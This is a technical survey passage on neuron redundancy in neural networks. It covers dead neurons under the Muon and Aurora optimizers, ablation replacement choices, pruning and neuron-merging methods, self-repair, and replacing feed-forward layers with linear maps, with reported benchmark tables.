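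However, a transformer's feed-forward layer usually has several times more neurons than inputs. Suppose three neurons share two inputs and have average gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0). The update is already almost equally strong in both input directions, so Muon leaves it nearly unchanged, and the third neuron's weights move only a hundredth as far as the others'. In general, with m neurons and n inputs, the squared lengths of the update's rows, one per neuron, add up to n, but Muon doesn't necessarily divide this total evenly among the neurons.

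A neuron that hardly changes during training has little chance to become useful. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the weights leading out of such a neuron also receive weak gradients, which would keep the neuron's own gradients small. In the networks they trained with Muon, some neurons received updates of roughly average size and the rest received almost none, and the weakest neurons fell behind early and never recovered.

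They then looked for the same problem in Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2, the released models discussed in the previous section. They froze each model's weights, accumulated gradients for 1,000 steps, and called a neuron dead if its squared row length in the Muon update was below 1% of the layer's average for both of its incoming weight matrices and its typical activity was below 5% of the layer's median.

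| Model | Neurons examined | Dead neurons | Dead on every dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rnj-1 | 524,288 in all layers | 5,626 to 5,633 | at least 99.8% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 8,192 in the first layer | 2,338 to 2,341 | at least 99.8% |

The ranges cover four datasets of web text, mathematics and code. Rnj-1's early layers contain many dead neurons, but these are only about 1% of all its neurons. In Laguna-XS.2, every layer after the first is split into many small "experts" with fewer neurons than inputs. Muon should update the neurons in such layers evenly, and Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in these layers.

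This pattern supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because neither model has a version trained with another optimizer for comparison. Dewulf and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may also have small gradients because it has finished learning, although the requirement of low activity makes this explanation less likely. Muon can't be the only cause of dead neurons in early layers, since OPT has many and Meta released it two years before Muon appeared.

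The training experiments provide better evidence of how much dead neurons hurt performance. Dewulf and colleagues first tried U-NorMuon, a variant of Muon that rescales the neurons' updates to equal lengths. This prevented neurons from dying but made the update less even across input directions. Their Aurora optimizer alternates between equalizing the lengths and evening out the update across input directions until both conditions nearly hold. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks for models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters, along with the larger model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

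| Optimizer | Prevents dead neurons | Average, 340M | Average, 1.1B | MMLU, 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | no | 45.6 | 56.0 | 29.7 |
| U-NorMuon | yes | 45.8 | 55.5 | 29.1 |
| Aurora | yes | 46.4 | 57.2 | 38.8 |

At 1.1 billion parameters, nearly all of Aurora's advantage over Muon comes from MMLU, and the average of the other seven scores is only 0.1 higher. U-NorMuon also keeps its neurons alive but does slightly worse than Muon. Keeping neurons alive is therefore not enough to raise benchmark scores at this size, and part of Aurora's benefit may come from its more even update.

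Two other results suggest that the dead neurons wasted capacity. In the 340-million-parameter model, U-NorMuon reduced the validation loss (the prediction loss on text held out from training) from 2.591 to 2.561. Rescaling the updates of every weight matrix, instead of only those with more neurons than inputs, gave a smaller improvement, to 2.568. Aurora's advantage over Muon also grew steadily as Dewulf and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers, and Muon should neglect more neurons in wider layers.

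### Neurons silenced by a penalty

Engineers may also make neurons inactive on purpose to save computation. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues did this in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the neurons' activations to the training loss. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 5,632 gated neurons per layer, with ReLU as the gate's activation function. The penalty reduced the average number active on a token from 911 to 29.

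It also left more than 30% of the neurons inactive, meaning they did not fire once during a training step of about a million tokens. Most of these neurons became inactive within the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps. A ReLU neuron that is off for every input receives no gradient from the data, so it can recover only if changes in earlier layers happen to reactivate it.

The effect on quality was small. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Cross-entropy, the average prediction loss, rose from 2.255 to 2.297, which raised perplexity from about 9.5 to 9.9.

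To see whether the inactive neurons were responsible, Cetin and colleagues trained another model with the same penalty but revived inactive neurons after each step by shrinking their gate weights by 10% and adding a little random noise. Almost no neurons stayed inactive in this model. Accuracy was 46.6%, but cross-entropy was 2.298, practically the same as before, and an average of 29 neurons were still active on each token.

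The neurons' inactivity therefore doesn't explain the higher loss. The penalty on activity probably does, since it limits how many neurons the model can use at once, however many are available. This favours the spare-capacity explanation, but only for models trained with such a penalty. Without it, the revived neurons might have contributed more.

### Putting idle neurons to work

Sager and colleagues found a way to change how many neurons a network uses while it learns the same task in essentially the same way. They trained a network with 256 neurons in its first hidden layer to add numbers modulo 31, where 20 + 15 gives 4. About 84 of these neurons were nearly unused after training, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average.

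Neurons become redundant through a competition between the gradient and weight decay. Sager and colleagues used the Adam optimizer and added the decay term to the gradient before Adam processed it. Adam largely ignores the overall size of its input, so the update depends on the ratio of the gradient to the decay term. If a neuron's gradient is ten times its decay term, the update mostly fits the data, but if it is a tenth of the decay term, the update mostly shrinks the weights. Smaller outgoing weights then weaken the gradient further.

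Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in the layer. The network then used all of them, but its accuracy on new sums fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Both this network and the original solved the problem by representing numbers as angles on a circle. The unused neurons in the original network evidently hadn't hurt its performance on this task.

The idle neurons later served as spare capacity for learning a related task, however. The original network learned subtraction in about 650 epochs, but it took about 1,200 if Sager and colleagues first removed its idle neurons. The network that used all its neurons took about 1,480, slightly longer than a new network. The idle neurons gave no such advantage with multiplication, which every pretrained network learned more slowly than a new one did.

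In a language model with 30 million parameters, the same imbalance looks more like a fault. With Adam and the same kind of weight decay, 24% of the feed-forward neurons were nearly unused. Balancing the decay separately for each neuron reduced this to 1.3% and also lowered the validation loss. With AdamW, a common version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, only 0.9% were nearly unused.

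The tasks probably explain the difference. There are only 961 pairs of numbers to add modulo 31, and a fraction of the layer can handle them all. A small language model always has more to learn, so it can use any neuron that training keeps active. An idle neuron is therefore more likely to be a waste when the network is small for its task. Balancing the decay may have helped the language model in other ways too, but the result fits with Aurora's growing advantage in wider layers.

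The training method also affects how many neurons one can delete afterwards. Sager and colleagues trained addition networks with 2,048 neurons in the first hidden layer, then deleted as many of those neurons as they could while keeping accuracy at 95%. Ordinary training left 33 to 98 neurons, and training with equal gradients left 138 to 229, although both networks started at 99.8% accuracy. The number of neurons left after deletion therefore can't be taken as the number the task requires.

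## Removing and merging neurons in trained networks

Sager and colleagues counted how many neurons they could delete from a trained network before its accuracy fell. Deletion tests like this are the most common evidence for redundancy because they require only the network and some data. The results depend heavily on how the experimenter runs the test, including which value replaces the deleted neuron's activity.

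### What to put in a neuron's place

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activity with a value that does not depend on the current input. The usual choices are zero, the neuron's mean activity, and its activity on another, randomly chosen input (resampling).

Suppose a neuron's activity has mean m and variance s², and it feeds the output directly with a weight of 1. Replacing the activity with its mean gives a mean squared error of s². Replacing it with zero (zero ablation) gives s² + m². Replacing it with the neuron's activity on another randomly chosen input (resampling) gives 2s², because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance. For a neuron whose activity is 5 on half the inputs and 7 on the other half, the three errors are 1, 37 and 2. Zero ablation would make this neuron look vital, although the constant 6 replaces it fairly well.

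When later layers are nonlinear, replacing a neuron's activity with its mean can change the output more than replacing it with another constant. Suppose the activity a is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, and the output is the activity of a later neuron, ReLU(1 − a). Replacing a with its mean, 1, changes the output on 90% of inputs, while replacing it with 0 changes the output on only 10%.

| Replacement for a | Mean squared error |
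|---|---|
| Mean (1) | 0.9 |
| Resampled | 0.18 |
| Zero | 0.1 |
| Best constant (0.1) | 0.09 |

Using the mean does worst here because it switches the later neuron off on every input. A similar effect may explain why, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), setting units to their means damaged image classifiers more than setting them to zero.

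Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which ablation does damage. Deletion removes information that later layers rely on. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of values it has never received before. In their example, a classifier relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without the component's information, the sensible output is a probability of one half for each label, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.69. If resampling supplies the component's value from the other input, the classifier assigns probability one to the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

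To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use the constant that keeps the network's predictions closest to the originals. They find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Using this constant is also the fairest test of whether a constant could replace a neuron.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks of the smallest GPT-2 model, using sentences where the model must choose which of two names comes next. Ablating one component raised the KL divergence by an average of 0.058 with zero, 0.056 with resampling, 0.041 with the mean and only 0.0035 with the optimal constant. None of these replacements carries information about the input, so they attribute the excess over 0.0035 to spoofing. The experiment covers one narrow task and components much larger than neurons, and it allows a different constant at each position in the sentence. Even so, a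 tenfold difference is large enough that the choice of replacement can determine whether a component appears important or redundant.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated many neurons at once. Their neurons are the numbers that attention heads compute just before their final weight matrix, and have no activation function. Besides the usual replacement values, they tried setting each neuron to its peak, meaning its most common activation. The table shows each model's accuracy after they ablated a random half of these neurons. OPT and Mistral predict the next token, RoBERTa fills in missing tokens, and ViT classifies images.

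| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled (best version) | 29.9% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

Mistral loses 9 percentage points with one replacement for half of its attention neurons and at least 33 with another. The three constants differ much less, and some of the gaps between them are within the variation from one random half to another. The constants nearly coincide for most of these neurons because their activities are centred on zero. Resampling was especially damaging because Pochinkov and colleagues took the values from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or, for images, random pixels.

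### Scoring neurons for removal

A layer of 10,000 neurons has far too many subsets to test, so engineers give each neuron a score and remove the lowest-scoring ones. One simple score is how much the next layer's weighted sums change when the neuron is set to zero, averaged over a sample of inputs. On an input x, the change is a vector of length |a(x)|·‖w‖, where a(x) is the neuron's activity and w is its list of outgoing weights. A neuron with a typical activity of 0.1 and outgoing weights of length 10 scores 1, while one with an activity of 2 and weights of length 0.2 scores 0.4. Ranking by activity alone would remove the first neuron before the second, even though removing the first changes the weighted sums more.

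This score ignores what the later layers do with the change. Loss-based scores estimate that from derivatives. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's activity a, and h is its curvature, then setting the activity to zero changes the loss by approximately

−g·a + ½·h·a².

A first-order score uses only the first term, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A second-order score adds the curvature, which takes more computation.

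The second term, which accounts for curvature, can change whether removing a neuron appears to lower or raise the loss. Suppose a network outputs 3, of which one neuron contributes 1, and the right answer is 2.8. The squared error is 0.04, with g = 0.4 and h = 2. To first order, removing the neuron lowers the loss by 0.4, which is impossible because squared error can't be negative. With the curvature term, the estimate is a rise of 0.6. This matches the actual change, since the new output is 2 and its squared error is 0.64.

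First-order scores also fail if the aim is to preserve the original output. The distance from that output is zero before any change and cannot go lower, so its slope is zero for every neuron. A first-order score therefore has to use another loss, usually the error on the correct labels, which means it measures usefulness for the task rather than closeness to the original function.

When several neurons are removed, the second-order estimate has an extra term for every pair. If two neurons contribute 1 and −1 to an output, removing either one causes a squared error of 1, but removing both causes no error. If both contribute 1, removing them together causes a squared error of 4, twice the sum of their separate errors. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, which is a reason to leave these terms out. Yann LeCun and colleagues left out the terms for pairs of weights in 1989, when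 they applied second-order scores to individual weights.

Reconstruction error takes account of the neurons already removed. Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos (2026), in *TropNNC*, describe a well-known version called ThiNet, which removes the parts of a layer that contribute least to the next layer's input. In outline, an engineer

1. records the next layer's weighted sums on a sample of inputs;
2. tries removing each neuron in turn and measures the squared change in those sums;
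3. removes the neuron that causes the smallest change;
4. repeats the search, always measuring the change from the original sums.

The procedure can exploit cancellation, but choosing one neuron at a time may miss the best set. If three neurons contribute u, −u and 0.5u, the procedure removes the third and then the second, which leaves an error of 0.25u², although removing the first two would have left no error.

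### Merging similar neurons

Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the exact merger of identical neurons to neurons that are only alike. Suppose neurons i and j have incoming weights w_i and w_j, with the bias counted as one of the weights. To delete j, they add its outgoing weight a_j to that of i. A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so the resulting error in the next layer is at most

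|a_j|·‖w_i − w_j‖·‖x‖.

"Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks" (Srinivas and Babu, 2015) scores each pair of neurons by a_j²·‖w_i − w_j‖², where w_i and w_j are the neurons' incoming weights and a_j is neuron j's outgoing weight, and merges the lowest-scoring pair first. The method needs no data. By merging neurons in fully connected layers, it removed up to 85% of a digit classifier's parameters and about 35% of AlexNet's without much loss of accuracy.

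TropNNC clusters neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights, then replaces each group with one neuron that has the average of the group's incoming weights and the sum of its outgoing weights. An earlier method averaged both, which shrinks the group's effect. For example, 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.2x) equals 4.2x for positive x. Averaging both sets of weights gives 2·ReLU(1.1x), or 2.2x, while TropNNC's rule gives 4·ReLU(1.1x), or 4.4x.

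The remaining error arises because the plain average counts both neurons equally, although the first has three times the outgoing weight. If the layer has a single output, TropNNC can weight the average by the outgoing weights and get 4.2x exactly. With several outputs, an exact match may be impossible. If a second output uses ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(1.2x), it needs an average closer to 1.2, but the merged neuron can have only one incoming weight. A further step in TropNNC searches for a good compromise.

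For a single output, Fotopoulos and colleagues prove that the error on inputs of length at most r is no greater than

√(r² + 1)·Σ min(‖c_i·w_i‖, δ),

where c_i is neuron i's outgoing weight and δ is the largest distance from any vector c_i·w_i to the centre of its group. The bound shrinks to zero as the groups tighten. Like the bounds from formal verification, it ignores cancellation, so it also grows with the number of neurons. With 1,000 neurons, δ = 0.01 and r = 10, it is about 100.

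In experiments on image classifiers, TropNNC performed about as well as ThiNet, which uses data, even though TropNNC uses only the network's weights. Like any method that compares weights, TropNNC can miss neurons that behave alike only on real inputs.

### Small average losses, large losses on some classes

Much of the interest in deleting neurons to understand a network comes from work by Morcos and colleagues. They deleted units in random order from three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, which were convolutional, a unit was a feature map, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image.

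As neurons were deleted, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on real labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and real labels, the five that did best on new images also lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst.

Morcos and colleagues also found that units that respond mainly to one class did not matter more than others. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095 in the digit classifier and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with confusing activity.

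That conclusion depends on measuring the loss of accuracy over all classes together. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) deleted single units from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Deleting a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A loss of that size in one class out of 365 lowers the overall average by only 0.14 points.

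For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Deleting more selective units tended to cause a larger drop on the worst-affected class, but not a larger drop in overall accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues chose units to hurt a particular class as much as possible, deleting five reduced accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and deleting ten reduced it by more than 40. Deleting the same number at random made almost no difference. Random deletion can therefore make a layer seem to have many spare units even when small sets of them are essential for recognizing particular classes.

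### Copies and compensation

As the example of two identical neurons showed, testing neurons one at a time can overestimate redundancy. Random deletion can underestimate it. Suppose a layer stores each of 1,000 pieces of information in three identical neurons, any one of which is enough. Deleting 10% of the neurons at random destroys all three copies of about one piece of information, deleting half destroys about 125 pieces, and deleting 80% destroys about 512. The network seems robust at first and then fails quickly, even though two thirds of the neurons could be removed without loss by keeping one from each group of three.

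Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network trained with dropout could protect itself by copying information just often enough to survive the share of neurons that dropout removes. Consistent with this, digit classifiers trained on shuffled labels with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30% lost little accuracy until about that share of their neurons had been removed, after which accuracy fell sharply.

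A later neuron can also act as a backup without being a copy. Suppose a neuron a carries a signal s ≥ 0 to the output, and a later neuron b receives s by another route and computes ReLU(s − a). Normally a = s, so b is always zero and the output a + b equals s. If a is deleted, b equals s and the output doesn't change. Each neuron therefore seems redundant, and b seems dead, but deleting both loses the signal.

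Language models show such compensation, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, a later one often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so models don't need random deletions during training to develop backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested individual attention heads on a broad sample of text. When a head was ablated, later parts of the model restored some of its effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

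Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to feed-forward neurons that normally weaken a prediction, but weaken it less when the attention head supporting that prediction is deleted. Another part comes from normalization, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. If a vector has two perpendicular components of lengths 3 and 4, normalization divides both by 5. If the first is deleted, normalization divides the second by 4, so it grows from 0.8 to 1.

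Both studies concern attention, and neither shows how strongly a model compensates for the loss of a single feed-forward neuron. They do show that deleting one component can have little effect either because the model didn't use it or because the model used it but had a partial substitute. Deleting the component together with its likely substitutes can distinguish these cases.

### Enough neurons for a new classifier

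Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) used a different kind of test in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* and reported some of the highest estimates of redundancy, 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet, two early language models. They counted as neurons the numbers that each layer passes to the next (9,984 in total in BERT), not the hidden neurons of the feed-forward layers.

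In one study, researchers grouped neurons with correlated activity, kept one at random from each group, and trained new classifiers on the kept neurons to label words or sentences. With about 15% of BERT's neurons, the classifiers did as well on average as with all of them. At this setting, the method could join groups whose average correlation was as low as 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 91% of a neuron's variance unexplained, so many of the discarded neurons probably held information that the classifiers did not need, rather than duplicating other neurons.

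Single tasks can need even fewer neurons. To keep at least 97% of its performance, a classifier needed 10 of BERT's neurons for detecting duplicate questions and 750 for dividing sentences into phrases. For tasks like detecting duplicate questions, however, Dalvi and colleagues had first trained BERT itself on the task, which can concentrate the answer in a few neurons.

It is much easier for a subset of neurons to support a new classifier than to preserve the model's output. The discarded neurons still run inside the model and help compute the ones the classifier reads. The classifier also learns new weights for the neurons it receives, while the model's own next layer has fixed weights. Finally, most tasks need only a small part of the information in a layer. If 1,000 neurons each record a different, unrelated fact, a classifier for one fact can ignore the other 999 neurons, although the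 model may use them all.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, ran a similar test on image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They trained a new linear classifier on a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer. With 20% of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of a ResNet50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the full layer's accuracy. Different random subsets did about equally well.

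A likely reason is that a large enough random subset of neurons captures most of the variation that the new task uses. When k was more than about 20% of the layer, a classifier trained on k random neurons did about as well as one trained on the layer's first k principal components, which are its main directions of variation.

How many neurons can be removed depends on the task and the layer's width. A classifier on the ResNet50 could lose 90% of the neurons and still keep 90% of the full layer's performance on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but could lose only 20% of the neurons on a set of 102 kinds of flower. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with only 8 neurons in this layer, a classifier needed nearly all of them.

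The losses were again uneven. As Nanda and colleagues dropped neurons, the Gini coefficient of the per-class accuracies (a measure of their inequality) rose, meaning that a few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

### Deleting neurons from language models

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues removed feed-forward neurons from four Qwen2.5 models, two specialised in mathematics and two in programming. To score each neuron, they took its average absolute activity on the model's own task, subtracted its average on reading comprehension and everyday conversation, and divided the difference by the neuron's standard deviation. They then removed the same share of low-scoring neurons from every layer.

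Afterwards they gave each smaller model recovery training on about 7,000 examples of its task, using LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. In the table, the first number in each cell is accuracy right after removal, and the second is accuracy after recovery training.

| Neurons removed | Math, 7B | Math, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
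| 5% | 93.3 → 93.1 | 82.5 → 82.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 47.6 → 48.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 → 92.6 | 82.1 → 82.2 | 79.3 → 82.3 | 45.1 → 50.6 |
| 15% | 89.2 → 90.3 | 76.5 → 78.7 | 74.4 → 82.9 | 38.4 → 51.2 |
| 20% | 85.7 → 88.3 | 68.9 → 74.4 | 65.9 → 78.1 | 32.9 → 44.5 |
| 35% | 57.9 → 73.8 | 22.4 → 51.3 | 43.3 → 68.3 | 6.7 → 31.1 |

Siam and colleagues put the limit at 15% to 20%, beyond which accuracy falls more steeply. That limit fits the mathematics models reasonably well but not the smaller programming model, which lost 15 points when only 5% of its neurons were gone.

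Removing neurons also changed the models' behaviour in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. With 15% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still solved 89% of the problems, but in 17% of its answers it failed to stop and repeated itself. With 30% removed, it solved 69% of the problems and failed to stop almost every time. Siam and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the solution came before the repetition. Any comparison of whole outputs would show an almost complete change at 30%.

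The score is also a questionable measure of redundancy, because it compares a neuron's activity on two kinds of text and ignores its outgoing weights. Siam and colleagues point out that a neuron with activities of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on conversation can score the same as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is far more active on mathematics. A method that estimated each neuron's effect on the output might remove more neurons. Still, in all four models, removing neurons by score lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

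When Siam and colleagues instead removed the highest-scoring neurons, accuracy on the model's own task fell to zero once about 10% of neurons were gone, while performance on the other tasks stayed relatively stable. The top 10% must therefore include neurons that the task needs. But losing a few crucial neurons could cause the same collapse, so the result doesn't show that most of the top 10% are essential or that the other 90% are redundant. Removing low-scoring neurons did the most harm to reading comprehension and conversation, so neurons that seem unnecessary for mathematics may be important for other tasks.

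### What recovery training hides

After the smaller programming model lost 35% of its neurons, recovery training raised its score from 6.7% to 31.1%. This is useful to someone who wants a small model, but it shows little about what the lost neurons did, because the remaining ones have learned to perform some of their functions. In the extreme case, an engineer could discard a whole network and train a smaller one from scratch. If that succeeded, it would show that the task does not need the larger size, but not which of the original neurons were redundant.

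The same problem affects the claim in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (Wang, 2026) that a neuron is redundant if it contributes little to how a layer changes the relations between its neurons. The method records each neuron's values before and after the activation function on a sample of inputs and rescales them to the same mean and variance. It then builds one graph from the values before the activation function and another from the values after, linking each neuron to those with the most similar values. Finally, it finds the directions in which the two graphs differ most, scores each neuron by how far it lies from its neighbours along these directions, and removes the lowest-scoring neurons in several rounds.

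Because of the rescaling, the score does not reflect the size of a neuron's activity, and it does not include outgoing weights. It may also fail to distinguish linear neurons from useless ones. A ReLU neuron that is always on has the same values before and after the activation function, so a group of such neurons would barely distort the graph, but deleting them would lose whatever information they carry.

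Wang reports these results after recovery training. In the language models, the method removed attention heads, or parts of them, as well as feed-forward neurons.

| Network and task | Parameters removed | Original accuracy | Accuracy after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 53.3% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 68.6% | 71.7% |
| BERT-base, sentiment | 27.1% | 87.4% | 85.9% |
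| TinyLlama-1.1B, sentiment | 52.9% | 93.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sentiment | 43.5% | 91.9% | 82.3% |

Removing fewer than half of a network's neurons can remove half of its parameters. The number of weights between two hidden layers is the product of their widths, so removing 30% of the neurons in each layer removes 51% of those weights.

The improvements in the first two rows probably come from extra training. Wang trained LeNet-5 for one pass through the data before removal and one after, and AlexNet for five before and five after. LeNet-5 can reach about 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, so the original network, at 93%, could still have improved a lot with more training. A fairer comparison would include the original network with the same additional training, and a network retrained after random neurons were removed.

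Wang tested the score without recovery training on only one network, LeNet-5, by temporarily deleting small groups of units. Deleting high-scoring groups reduced accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more than deleting low-scoring ones, a small but statistically clear difference. The score is therefore somewhat useful for deciding which units to remove first, but this test does not show how many can be removed at once without retraining.

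## Replacing neurons and layers with linear or polynomial functions

Deletion tests can make a simple neuron look complicated. Removing a ReLU neuron that is always on may badly damage the network, even though a linear function could replace the neuron exactly. To find such neurons, researchers fit a simpler function to what a neuron or layer does on sample inputs, then substitute that function for the original.

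### Neurons that are nearly always on

Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, look for ReLU neurons that fire on almost every input. Their procedure is to

1. run the network on sample data and record each neuron's activation rate, the share of inputs on which it fires;
2. treat every neuron whose rate reaches a threshold as linear;
3. multiply the incoming and outgoing weights of these neurons to get direct connections from the layer before to the layer after;
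4. remove the neurons, then lower the threshold by 0.05 and repeat.

The direct connections that replace linear neurons also have parameters. Between two layers of 100 neurons, each neuron has 201 parameters, counting its bias, while connecting the two layers directly takes 10,000. All the linear neurons in a layer can share the same direct connections, so the replacement saves parameters if it removes at least 50 neurons. Dobler and Lemmerich leave a layer unchanged if it has too few linear neurons.

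They also checked whether the weights alone guarantee that any neuron is linear. From the second hidden layer on, a neuron whose weights and bias are all non-negative is always on, because ReLUs pass it only non-negative numbers. Among 61 networks trained on different classification tasks, they found 18 neurons with such weights, but all 18 were in the first hidden layer, where inputs can be negative. Every linear neuron they removed was therefore linear only according to the sample. (Formal verification can prove more neurons always on, because it also uses the range of the inputs.)

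One network was trained on data about Titanic passengers and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each shrank by about 10% with no change in performance, and by up to a third with a small rise in loss. The loss stayed flat until the threshold fell to 0.70 in one network and 0.60 in the other.

However, a neuron that fires on 60% of inputs is far from linear. The method also replaces it with its pre-activation z instead of the best-fitting line, which makes the squared error almost four times as large as necessary if z is normally distributed. The flat loss is therefore better evidence of how much error these networks tolerate than of how many linear neurons they have. The Fashion-MNIST network was only about 74% accurate, while fully connected networks can get close to 90%, and a better-trained network might tolerate less error.

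Dobler and Lemmerich also compressed the 61 networks to a quarter of their size, lowering the threshold as far as necessary. Most kept their accuracy, but a few lost as much as 50 percentage points. Many of these tasks may not need a network with five hidden layers.

### Straight stretches in language-model neurons

No part of the GELU curve is exactly straight, but a short stretch of it is nearly straight. In *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that about 65% of a typical neuron's pre-activations fall within a fifth of their full range.

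An initial experiment on Falcon-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, replaced GELU in the feed-forward layers with a linear function fitted to recorded activity. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 75% to zero.

TARDIS approximates each neuron's GELU with a line fitted only to the range where most of the neuron's pre-activations fall. For each token, it first computes the layer using the line for every neuron, which takes a single matrix multiplication. It then uses a low-precision copy of the incoming weights to predict which neurons are outside their range, and recomputes those with GELU. Each neuron gets only one line because every combination of lines needs its own matrix. With two lines per neuron, a layer of 10,000 neurons would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ matrices.

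With 70% compression of the feed-forward layers, Falcon-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.6 to 7.3, and its LAMBADA accuracy hardly changed, at 74.3%. With 80% compression, perplexity was 13.4 and accuracy 61.7%. The linear approximations work as long as the exceptions, where they don't fit, are handled separately. But the exceptions differ from token to token, so the model still needs all its original weights. Like activation sparsity, the method saves computation but doesn't show that the neurons are redundant.

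OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, is the clearest example of a model whose neurons can be replaced with linear functions. About 95% of its pre-activations are negative, and ReLU outputs zero for all of these, so one line per neuron fits nearly all inputs. The replacement raised perplexity only from 10.9 to 11.1.

Gated neurons are harder to replace with linear functions. Even with a linear gate, a gated neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input, so its output is quadratic and a single matrix can't represent a layer of them. Hu and colleagues estimate that applying their method to Llama-2-7B would multiply its number of parameters by 254.

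### Fitting an affine map to a whole layer

Instead of simplifying neurons one at a time, one can replace an entire feed-forward layer with a single affine map Wx + b. If x is the layer's input and y its output, the map with the smallest mean squared error is

W = C_yx·C_xx⁻¹, b = E[y] − W·E[x],

where C_xx is the covariance matrix of the inputs and C_yx the covariance between outputs and inputs. The linear recoverability is

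R² = 1 − E‖y − Wx − b‖² / E‖y − E[y]‖²,

measured on data that played no part in the fit. In GPT-2, where a layer with d inputs has 4d neurons, the map has about an eighth as many parameters as the layer it replaces.

A layer can be much closer to linear than its individual neurons are. The best affine approximation of the layer is the sum of the best affine approximations of its neurons, weighted by their output weights. In the layer's output, the neurons' linear parts may reinforce each other while their errors mostly cancel. For example, 1,000 ReLU neurons might have equal output weights and jointly normal pre-activations with mean zero and pairwise correlations of 0.1. The best affine fit then leaves 27% of each neuron's variance unexplained, but only 3.4% of the variance of their sum.

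An affine map can replace all the neurons in this layer at once with an R² of almost 0.97, even though no single neuron is close to linear. A high R² for a layer is therefore evidence that its neurons are jointly redundant, but it doesn't show how many are redundant individually.

### What a linear layer costs in perplexity

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced feed-forward layers with fitted maps, one layer at a time, in two GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained for research. Balogh fitted each map on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and measured the rise in perplexity on other Wikipedia text. The table shows the layers with the smallest and largest rises in perplexity, numbered from zero.

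| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 23 of 24 | layer 8: 1.6% | layer 23: 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | all 36 | layer 5: 0.4% | layer 31: 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5: 8.6% | layer 2: 118% |
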